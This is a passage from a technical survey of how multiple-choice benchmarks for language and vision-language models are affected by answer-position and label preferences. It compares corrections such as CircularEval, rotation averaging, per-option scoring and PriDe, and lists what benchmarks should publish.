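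*DialToM* reports an even sharper contrast between positions and content, this time in people. Yadav and colleagues had three people without special training answer each of 900 questions about what someone in a conversation believed, wanted or felt. Their accuracy was between 24% and 32%, depending on the kind of conversation, and they chose the four positions 27%, 25%, 23% and 25% of the time. From these figures alone, a reader would conclude that they had been guessing.

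Their errors suggest otherwise, because people who missed the same item usually chose the same distractor. On items that at least two people missed, the normalised entropy of the wrong answers was 0.083, on a scale from 0 (all on one distractor) to 1 (spread evenly over all three). Random guessing would give about 0.59 rather than 1, because two or three people can rarely spread their errors evenly over three distractors.

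Yadav and colleagues conclude that the distractors misled people as intended, but a recording error could also explain the result. People did no better than chance, which is odd because most of the language models scored above 80% on questions of this type. If the answer key listed the options in a different order from the one people saw, people who agreed on the right answer would appear to agree on a wrong one. Under either explanation, people were responding to the content of the options, but neither their accuracy nor how often they chose each position would show this.

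The same thing happens with images. *Seeing is Believing*, an October 2026 study, uses 4,500 four-option questions about unusual scenes, such as a square watermelon. The answer most people would expect without seeing the image is wrong. Without the images, GPT-5.5 got only 39 questions right, whereas random guessing would get about 1,125 right.

With the image, GPT-5.5 answered 70% of the remaining questions correctly and repeated its no-image answer on 26%, so about 87% of its errors repeated that answer. The published rates imply a share between 81% and 95% for all 24 models, compared with 33% if errors were spread evenly across the wrong options.

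A fixed preference for one letter is unlikely to explain the errors, because it would have produced far more correct answers without the image if the answer keys were balanced. The models' errors depend on content, although the test makes such errors more likely by including an answer that fits ordinary expectations. Shuffling the options would spread these errors evenly over the positions.

### Evenness within an item and across items

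*Seeing is Believing* examines how evenly a model divides its probability among the options of a single item, rather than how evenly its choices or errors are spread over many items. It treats near-even probabilities as a sign of a lucky guess.

The researchers collected questions that a model had answered correctly without the image and removed the badly worded ones. They then calculated the model's probability for each option. If no option reached 65%, they classified the model's correct answer as "Chance Success". In their example, Qwen3-VL-2B was asked for the date of the spring equinox. It gave the correct date, 20 March, a probability of 28.3%, only 1.5 points more than the next option. The three wrong dates got 24.1%, 26.8% and 20.8%.

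The 65% limit is rather strict. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 60% and divides the rest among three others has some evidence for its answer, but its success would count as chance under the rule. Near-even probabilities, like those in the equinox example, are much better evidence of guessing.

A model can spread its probability almost evenly across the options on each item and still choose the same position every time. Suppose a model has no relevant information about any item, so all the content scores are equal, but the first position gets a bonus of 0.2. On every item, the first option then has a probability of 29% and each of the other three about 24%. The model answers A on every item if the evaluator records the most probable option, but on only about 29% of items if its answers are drawn at random from these probabilities.

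Evenly spread errors can also come from a confident model. A model that always picks the look-alike may be 99% confident in every wrong answer, yet its errors will be spread evenly across positions if the options are shuffled. An evaluator can therefore learn little from an even spread about how certain the model was on any one item.

In *TopoPerception*, Zhou and colleagues left each model at its default level of randomness, so o4-mini's even choices may partly reflect random draws from near-even probabilities. If the model had been set to always select its most probable answer, it might have favoured one option.

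### Other sources of even errors

Opposite position preferences can cancel out when an evaluator pools errors from several models. If one model puts 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its errors at positions A to D, and another makes the same number of errors in the reverse pattern, their combined errors are even.

In HumbleBench, for example, DeepSeek-VL2 favored the first two answer positions and Ovis-2 favored the last. With the options shuffled, DeepSeek-VL2 scored above 50% when the correct answer was in either of the first two positions, and between 24% and 27% when it was in any of the other three. But when Tong and colleagues shuffled the options, the average rate at which the 20 open models chose "none of the above" fell only from 8.2% to 7.9%.

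Pooling errors across models may also have masked preferences for content in *Mind's Eye*. In mental rotation, the look-alike attracted about 45% of InternVL3.5's errors but only 27% of LLaVA's and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. With at most 100 items in each task, such differences could easily be due to chance, but the pooled test could not have detected them if they were real. Pooling across subjects can likewise hide a single model's position preferences when they differ by subject, as Gemini 1.5 Pro's did on the school puzzles in *NTSEBENCH*.

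Shuffling the answer options can also spread errors evenly across the letters, so counting letters won't reveal a preference for particular content, such as "none of the above" or mild levels of image damage.

A strong model may make too few errors to reveal a preference for one option. A model with 95% accuracy on 400 four-option questions makes 20 errors. If it chose A in 8 of them instead of the expected 5, the difference could easily be due to chance.

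### Measurements that separate the cases

The table includes the three imagined models from earlier and two more that both score 40%. It assumes that an evaluator tries each item in four rotations, a guessing model guesses afresh each time, and every item has one look-alike distractor.

| Model | Accuracy | Right in all four rotations | Answer changes at least once | Look-alike's share of errors |
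|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses on every item | 25% | 0.4% | 98% | 33% |
| Knows 80%, guesses on the rest | 85% | 80% | 20% | 33% |
| Always picks the look-alike | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Knows 20%, guesses on the rest | 40% | 20% | 79% | 33% |
| Knows 40%, picks the look-alike on the rest | 40% | 40% | 0% | 100% |

Comparing accuracy with chance should come first, since it immediately distinguishes the three original models. Neither accuracy nor error positions can distinguish the two models that score 40%, since both spread their errors evenly. When the options are reordered, however, the model that guesses changes its answer on 79% of the items, while the one that picks the look-alike never does.

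Stable answers alone are no better a sign of ability than evenly spread errors, because a model can choose the same wrong answer in every order of the options. *CMMU* counts a question as solved only if the model answers it correctly in every rotation. In the table, this score is very close to the share of items that each model really knows. The score can be too strict for real models, which may lean towards the right answer without choosing it in every order.

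The ratio of worst to best accuracy across positions of the correct answer, which Ma and colleagues use, works less well. It is 1 both for the model that guesses on every question and for the one that knows 80% of the answers, so it has to be reported alongside accuracy.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of text-only law-school admission questions, combines several of these checks. It compares the letter counts with an even split and compares each model's accuracy before and after shuffling. It also uses an equivalence test to check whether the data can rule out a difference larger than 2 percentage points, which avoids treating a weak, non-significant result as proof of no difference. Each question is asked five times, and the study reports how often all five answers agree, which helps distinguish random guesses from fixed errors.

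The share of errors that fall on each type of distractor supplies the remaining information, but only if the test's makers labelled the distractors in advance, as in *Mind's Eye* and *ADAGE*. When a model scores well above chance and its errors fall mainly on the tempting distractors, it probably understands part of the questions it misses. If its errors fall equally on tempting and random distractors, it is more likely to be guessing on those items, provided there are enough errors to tell the difference.

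## Correcting for option order and answer preferences

An evaluator can correct for a default option by asking each question with its options in several orders and combining the answers, or by adjusting the model's probabilities before recording an answer. The first method works with any model, but the second requires access to the probabilities, which an evaluator of a commercial model may not have.

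### Requiring the key in every rotation

*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a strict scoring rule for image questions called CircularEval. The evaluator asks a question with *n* options *n* times, shifting the options by one place each time so that the correct answer appears once in each position. The model gets credit only if it picks the correct answer every time. In one example, a picture shows four apples, and the model gives the right number in three of the four rotations but answers "1" in the other, so it gets no credit.

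With CircularEval, a model gains almost nothing by guessing. If a model can answer 40% of the items on a four-option test and picks A on the rest, it is right in one rotation of each remaining item and wrong in three, so it fails all of those items and scores 40.0%. If it instead picks uniformly at random in each rotation, it gets all four rotations of an item right with probability (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4%, and scores 40.2% on average.

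The table compares CircularEval with two more lenient ways of scoring the same four answers. The last column describes a model that has an independent 90% chance of being right each time and spreads its errors evenly.

| Score over four rotations | Knows 40%, always guesses A | Knows 40%, guesses evenly | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 55.0% | 55.0% | 90.0% |
| Majority vote | 40.0% | 51.5% | 98.0% |
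| CircularEval | 40.0% | 40.2% | 65.6% |

Ikuta, Wöhler and Aizawa (2024), in *MangaUB*, used a majority vote on a test about Japanese comics. An item counts as correct if the key is the model's single most common answer across the rotations. They added this score because CircularEval is stricter for items with more options, and some of theirs have six or seven. A model that is right 90% of the time passes both rotations of a two-option item 81% of the time, but all seven rotations of a seven-option item only 48% of the time. However, a model that guesses evenly among the options sometimes picks the key most often and gets credit under the majority vote, while a model that always picks A chooses each option once and gets none.

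CircularEval measures consistency as well as knowledge. In the additive-model example, the model fails the hard item because the first-position bonus makes it miss that item in two rotations. On a test with equal numbers of clear, hard and unreadable items, the bonus would lower the CircularEval score from about 67% to 33%. CircularEval stops a default from earning points, but it does not recover the score the model would have had without its preference. Random variation between runs lowers the score in the same way.

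The scoring rule can change how models rank. In the 2024 revision of MMBench, GPT-4V scored 85.1% with each question asked once, ahead of InternLM-XComposer2 with 83.8%. Under CircularEval, GPT-4V fell to 74.3% and InternLM-XComposer2 only to 79.1%. GPT-4V refused to answer in 1.8% of runs, mostly on questions about recognising celebrities, but Liu and colleagues estimate that refusals lowered its score by no more than about 2 points. OpenFlamingo v2 fell from 36.7% to 2.6%, so nearly all of its correct answers depended on the order of the options.

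Running every rotation takes a lot of compute, but the evaluator can stop at the first wrong answer. A model that guesses evenly among four options then needs about 1.3 runs on average for an item it doesn't know, while an item it knows still needs all four. Stopping early means the evaluator can't calculate the flip rate or the accuracy at each key position.

### Averaging over rotations

CircularEval penalises a position preference, whereas averaging log-probabilities over the rotations can remove it, as long as the additive model holds. Suppose that rotation *t* puts option *i* at position *j*. The logarithm of the option's probability is then

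log *p*ₜ(*i*) = *c*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ − log *Z*ₜ

where *Z*ₜ is the number that makes the probabilities in that rotation add up to 1. Over all *n* rotations, every option stands at every position once, so the average is

average for option *i* = *c*ᵢ + (*b*₁ + … + *b*ₙ)/*n* − (log *Z*₁ + … + log *Z*ₙ)/*n*

The last two terms are the same for every option, so they cancel when the evaluator converts the averages back into probabilities, leaving only the content scores. In the bird item, the bonus of 0.8 for the first position adds 0.2 to every option's average, and the yellow-headed blackbird has the highest probability, at 39%.

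Averaging the probabilities themselves doesn't have this property. Suppose an item has two options, the key leads by 0.4 on content, and the first position has a bonus of 2. The key's probability is 92% when it comes first and 17% when it comes second. The average is 54%, but the content scores alone would give 60%.

The letters stay in place while the options rotate, so the correction removes label bias along with position bias. It does not remove a preference for NOTA or for a tempting distractor, because that preference is part of the content score.

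Real models follow the additive model only roughly. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, averaged over rotations for 11 text models on two classification tasks with 20 options each. Reversing the option list changed 33% of the uncorrected answers on both tasks. After averaging, it changed 14% on one task and 18% on the other, but it would have changed none if the additive model were exact. Average accuracy on the two tasks rose by 7.2 and 5.9 points.

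Some of the remaining answer changes may occur because rotating the list never alters which option follows which, counting the first option as following the last. Four options have six such circular orders, each with four rotations, and shuffling or reversing the list usually produces a different circular order. Two options have only one, and on a two-option task the averaging eliminated the answer changes completely.

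An evaluator can also eliminate the remaining flips by always sorting the options alphabetically before rotating them. *IJev* (2026) describes a more elaborate method. It first orders the options by the scores the model gives each one alone, then reorders them by their averaged scores. With both methods, the model gets the same prompts whatever order the test lists the options in, so the flip rate is practically zero by construction.

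A flip rate of zero obtained by sorting the options does not show that order has no effect on the model's answers. When Zhang sorted the options of image questions, the answer probabilities from the single sorted list differed from the average over its rotations. Between 3% and 22% of the probability shifted between options, depending on the model and test.

Averaging requires *n* runs per item, which takes a lot of computation when the list of options is long. In the AnyJev tests, Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of runs by stopping once the leading option was far enough ahead. On an 18-option task, one model then needed 10.6 rotations on average, and its answers would differ from full averaging on less than 1% of items, with 95% confidence. The stopping rule met this standard in only two of the four cases tested.

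### Scoring each option alone

Order cannot matter if the model never sees a list. The evaluator can instead show the picture, the question and a single option, and ask whether that option is the correct answer. The option's score is

*f*ᵢ = log *P*(yes) − log *P*(no)

and the option with the highest score wins. A constant tendency to answer "yes" adds the same amount to every option, so it does not change the winner. This method also takes *n* runs. Zhang found that each run takes about as long as a run with the whole list, because processing the image takes most of the time.

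The drawback is that the model can't compare the options. In the bird item, it might accept each of the three blackbirds when judging them separately, although a comparison would favour one. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, the four Qwen models Zhang tested scored 5.8 points lower on average with this method than with rotation averaging. The missing comparison may not fully explain the lower scores. When Zhang showed the full list but still asked about one option at a time, accuracy on A-OKVQA fell by 2.1 points for one model and rose by 0.7 for another.

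"None of the above" (NOTA) makes no sense when shown without the other options. An evaluator could record NOTA whenever the model answers "no" to every concrete option, but a tendency to answer "yes" would then affect the results again. Llama 3 70B accepted 58% of the wrong options in the true-or-false experiment by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, so this rule would seldom record NOTA for it.

### Dividing out an estimated preference

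A cheaper correction estimates the model's preference once and then removes it from every answer. Let *p*ⱼ be the probability that the model gives position *j* on the current item, and *q*ⱼ its average probability for that position over many items. The corrected probability is proportional to

*p*ⱼ / (*q*ⱼ)^*α*

With *α* = 1 the division removes the whole estimated preference, and with a smaller *α* it removes only part.

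In the bird item, the recorded probabilities for A to D were about 44%, 30%, 10% and 16%. If the model's averages are 40% for A and 20% for each other letter, dividing by them with *α* = 1 and rescaling gives 28%, 38%, 13% and 21%, so the answer changes from A to B after a single run.

PriDe, the version that Zheng and colleagues proposed for text models, estimates a model's preference from a small sample of items, each shown with its options in every rotation. When Rosenthal and colleagues applied PriDe to image questions, LLaVA-1.5's score on A-OKVQA rose from 12.3% to 77.1%. Most of that gain probably came from getting valid answers rather than from removing a preference. Only about 14% of the model's written replies had been valid labels, whereas PriDe uses the label probabilities and so always produces a valid answer. On HRBench-4K, a test with high-resolution photographs, PriDe changed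 the scores of five of the seven models by half a point or less, but it raised Qwen2.5-VL's by almost 10 points.

Dividing by a model's average probability for each position assumes that an unbiased model would give every position the same average. If 40% of a test's correct answers are at A, an accurate model would average about 40% for A, and dividing by that average would penalise the model for being right. Shuffling the options before estimating the preference solves this problem for positions and letters.

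BOLD, from *Addressing Blind Guessing*, was an early correction of this type for video models. It ran the model three times, leaving out the video, the question and the text of the options in turn, combined the resulting probabilities into one estimate of the model's bias, and divided the model's original answer probabilities by that estimate. The largest gain was 7.94% in relative terms, or about 2.8 percentage points, for Video-LLaVA on the STAR test. The correction hardly changed the accuracy of SeViLA, whose answers were already fairly even. All three models in the study date from 2023, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

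### When the estimated preference is knowledge

Shuffling the options balances where each answer appears, but not how often it is correct. An evaluator who estimates a preference for particular answers instead of positions can therefore mistake knowledge for bias. For example, if "frisbee" is the correct answer on most of the items that list it, a model that often chooses it will usually be right. Dividing by the model's average probability for "frisbee" would then remove a useful judgement.

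Zhang tested this on A-OKVQA with 54 answers that each appeared in at least eight items. For each of the four Qwen models, the average probability of an answer correlated closely with how often that answer was correct (0.83 to 0.86). Dividing out these averages reduced each model's number of correct answers by 2 to 15, out of 1,145 items. The averages are a poor estimate of bias because they partly reflect the models' ability to identify the correct answer from the picture.

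Estimating the preference from grey images avoids that problem, but a model may behave differently with real pictures. Zhang subtracted each option's score with a grey image from its score with the real one. On the EuroSAT satellite images, Qwen3-VL-2B gave brushland about 50% of its probability for grey images and 26% for real ones, although only 11.5% of the images show brushland. Subtracting the grey scores raised the model's accuracy from 52.4% to 62.9%.

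The same correction lowered the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version by 3 points. With grey images, that model gave 80% of its probability to "lake or sea", but with real images it overused other classes. On A-OKVQA, the correction lowered the accuracy of all four Qwen models by between 4 and 9 points. With grey images, they had answered 41% to 45% of the questions correctly, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the correction removed useful clues that the models were getting from the text.

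Dividing out a model's preference for a hedge option such as "none of the above" (NOTA) changes that option's log-probability by a fixed amount. The correction therefore mainly moves the threshold for choosing NOTA, as a cautious prompt does.

### A correction that depends on confidence

If a preference mainly decides close items, a correction should matter most when the model is unsure. Atabuzzaman and colleagues built a method around this idea. They first average the model's label probabilities over questions with no content, then over a random 10% of the real questions. The mean of these two averages, shifted so that it adds up to zero, gives a bias value *B*ⱼ for each letter. The corrected logit is

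*L*ⱼ − *a* × *B*ⱼ, with *a* = 1 / [1 + exp(confidence − 2)]

where confidence is the highest logit minus the average logit. When confidence is 0, *a* is 0.88. It falls to 0.5 at a confidence of 2 and to 0.12 at 4.

The logits in the bird item are 2.0, 1.6, 0.5 and 1.0, so confidence is about 0.7 and *a* is 0.78. If the model's average probabilities are again 40% for A and 20% for each other letter, the method reduces A's 0.4 lead over B by 0.16, so the model still chooses A, the wrong answer. Dividing out the same preference with *α* = 1 would reduce the lead by 0.69 and change the answer to B.

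The method makes a weaker correction because it subtracts probabilities instead of their logarithms. Two averaged probabilities can differ by at most 1, so an option that leads by more than 0.88 always stays ahead, however strong the model's preference. This preserves confident answers but leaves some errors uncorrected in a strongly biased model.

LLaVA-v1.5-13B gained between 0 and 21.3 points from correction across the 20 sets of medium and hard questions that Atabuzzaman and colleagues report. Its accuracy on medium dog questions with names rose from 45.0% to 66.3%. It gained only 1.1 points on hard bird questions without names, where it had chosen "A" nearly three-quarters of the time. A correction can't help much when the model barely recognises the content or when the preference is too strong for it to offset. The changes for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were between −0.7 and +1.8 points, small enough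 that some may be due to chance.

The method needs the model's logits and a sample of the test, but no answer key. It works with more than one phrasing of the questions. LLaVA still gained 1.2 to 5.0 points after a language model rewrote the bird and dog questions in a more natural style.

### How the corrections compare on image questions

Zhang's November 2026 study is the most direct comparison for image models. It covers seven open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters: four from the Qwen family, LLaVA-OneVision, LLaVA-NeXT and Idefics3. It takes answers from label or yes/no probabilities, without written reasoning. The table averages the four Qwen models' results. The last column gives the share of answers that changed when Zhang reversed the list of options, first with a single order and then with rotation averaging.

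| Test and number of options | One order | Rotation average | Each option alone | Answers changed by reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA, 2–5 | 90.4% | 91.2% | 88.8% | 8% → 2% |
| CV-Bench, 2–6 | 82.2% | 82.6% | 80.6% | 8% → 2% |
| A-OKVQA with added distractors, 8 | 85.4% | 86.1% | 83.2% | 8% → 4% |
| A-OKVQA with added distractors, 16 | 82.9% | 84.8% | 80.6% | 11% → 4% |
| EuroSAT, 10 | 50.3% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 29% → 15% |
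| Pets, 26 | 86.1% | 88.4% | 88.5% | 13% → 7% |
| MMMU, 2–9 | 52.8% | 54.2% | 48.4% | 35% → 16% |

Rotation averaging reduced the flips in all 28 combinations of Qwen model and test, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.6. It raised accuracy in 24 of them, and the average gain was 1.02 points. However, results from the same test are not independent. In a statistical model that allows for this, the reduction in flips remained clear, but the accuracy gain was uncertain, with an estimate of 0.72 points and a 95% interval from −0.39 to 1.83.

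The other three models also flipped less on all four tests that Zhang ran in full. Their average accuracy gains were 0.1 points for LLaVA-OneVision, 2.0 for LLaVA-NeXT and 3.4 for Idefics3. Across all seven models, the estimated gain was 1.44 points (interval 0.60 to 2.28). Rotation averaging therefore makes answers much more consistent, but an evaluator should expect only a small change in accuracy.

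The results of scoring each option alone depended more on the model. On EuroSAT, this method beat rotation averaging by 5.5 points for LLaVA-OneVision but trailed it by 7.4 points for Idefics3.

Zhang also added preference division to the rotation average, with a separate estimate for each pairing of question and option list. Each estimate needed at least eight items with the same question and list, which A-OKVQA and MMMU do not have. For the Qwen models, the division added 0.3 to 2.2 points on Pets and 1.2 to 4.5 on EuroSAT, which each repeat one list throughout. Part of this gain may come from adjusting to the mix of answers in the test itself.

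### When a fixed list ties position to content

EuroSAT is the only test in the table where rotation averaging lowered average accuracy. Its ten land types always appear in the same order, so a position preference also favours particular land types. In the original order, Qwen3-VL-4B gave 17.6% of its probability to annual crop, the first option, although only 10.7% of the images show it. It gave 3.1% to pasture, the sixth option, although 6.7% of the images show it.

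Rotation averaging removed the early options' advantage. The model's accuracy rose from 30% to 51% on pasture, but fell from 55% to 36% on annual crop and from 46% to 32% on brushland. Overall accuracy fell from 57.3% to 54.5%. This loss looks statistically significant if the 1,000 images are treated as independent, but not if the analysis accounts for there being only ten land types.

Zhang then gave each image its own random order. Accuracy with a single list per image fell from 57.3% to 55.1%, while the rotation average stayed at 54.5%. Most of the apparent loss from averaging over rotations therefore arose because the original order happened to raise the model's score. A correction that lowers a score is not necessarily faulty, because it may have removed an accidental advantage. Randomising the list separately for each image prevents such an advantage.

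### Layout still matters after rotation

Scores can still depend on how the option list looks on the page after option order is controlled. Rosenthal and colleagues averaged accuracy over all rotations of the options in each of their 48 layouts, and the models chose the positions fairly evenly on most tests, but scores still varied across layouts.

The largest differences on A-OKVQA come mostly from models failing to reply in the required form. When the options were labeled with lowercase letters in double brackets and separated by commas, LLaVA-OneVision scored 3.8%, but only 4.4% of its replies were valid labels, and about 87% of those were correct. The scoring program accepted only exact matches, so it marked a reply such as "A." wrong when the correct answer was "A".

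Invalid replies can't explain other differences. With dots after the labels and line breaks between the options, LLaVA-OneVision scored 91.1% with capital letters and 59.9% with Roman numerals, though more than 99% of its replies were valid in both layouts. Qwen2.5-VL's scores varied much less, from about 85% to 88% in the layouts with commas or line breaks.

A layout that works well on one test does not reliably improve scores on another. Rosenthal and colleagues picked each model's best layout on HRBench-4K and used it on four other tests. The average score on A-OKVQA rose by 22 points, mainly because three models had failed with that test's standard layout. On the other three tests, the average change was between −1.0 and +0.7 points.

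PriDe did not make rankings from a single layout fully reliable either. Rosenthal and colleagues ranked the seven models by their average accuracy over all 48 layouts and used this ranking as the reference. With PriDe and a single layout, four models matched their reference rank on A-OKVQA and five on HRBench-4K, compared with three on each benchmark without any correction.

### What a benchmark should publish

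Readers can check for default options only if a benchmark reports more than accuracy. The table lists what they need.

| Information | Details to include | What readers can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Key distribution | Counts for each position and letter, overall and by category | How many points a default could gain or lose |
| Hedge rates | NOTA hit rate, false-NOTA rate, share of NOTA keys and exact wording | Whether a model rejects lists well or just often |
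| Accuracy by key position | A separate figure for each position, also by category | Which positions a model favours, and by how much |
| Flip rate | Number of orders, and the rate for repeated runs of one order | How often order changes an answer, apart from random variation |
| Ordering used | Fixed, shuffled or rotated, and the rule for combining answers | Whether scores from two studies are comparable |

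Average accuracy over the rotations and the CircularEval score are most useful when reported together. A model with 75% average accuracy and a CircularEval score of 72% answers consistently, while one with 75% and 45% changes many of its answers when the options are rotated. Average accuracy alone would hide this difference, and CircularEval alone would exaggerate it.

Testers do not need to run every item in a benchmark of thousands in every option order. Zhang suggests comparing the original and reversed orders on at least 100 to 200 items. Even 200 items give only a rough estimate, since a measured flip rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about ±6 percentage points. For the full test, shuffling each item's options once at random and using the same order for every model requires no extra runs and prevents a fixed hedge position or an uneven original answer key from affecting the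 comparison.

Rosenthal and colleagues recommend reporting the exact labels, punctuation and separators, along with the readout and the share of invalid replies, and checking that each model's tokenizer keeps the labels as separate tokens. They also recommend adding a version without options, because model rankings can differ greatly between the two formats. On A-OKVQA, the seven models' rankings with and without options were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.09. On V\*Bench the correlation was 0.67.

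The most useful addition is a file with every answer, the order of the options in each prompt, and the answer key. Other researchers can use this file to calculate all the rates in the table and apply new scoring rules without running the models again.
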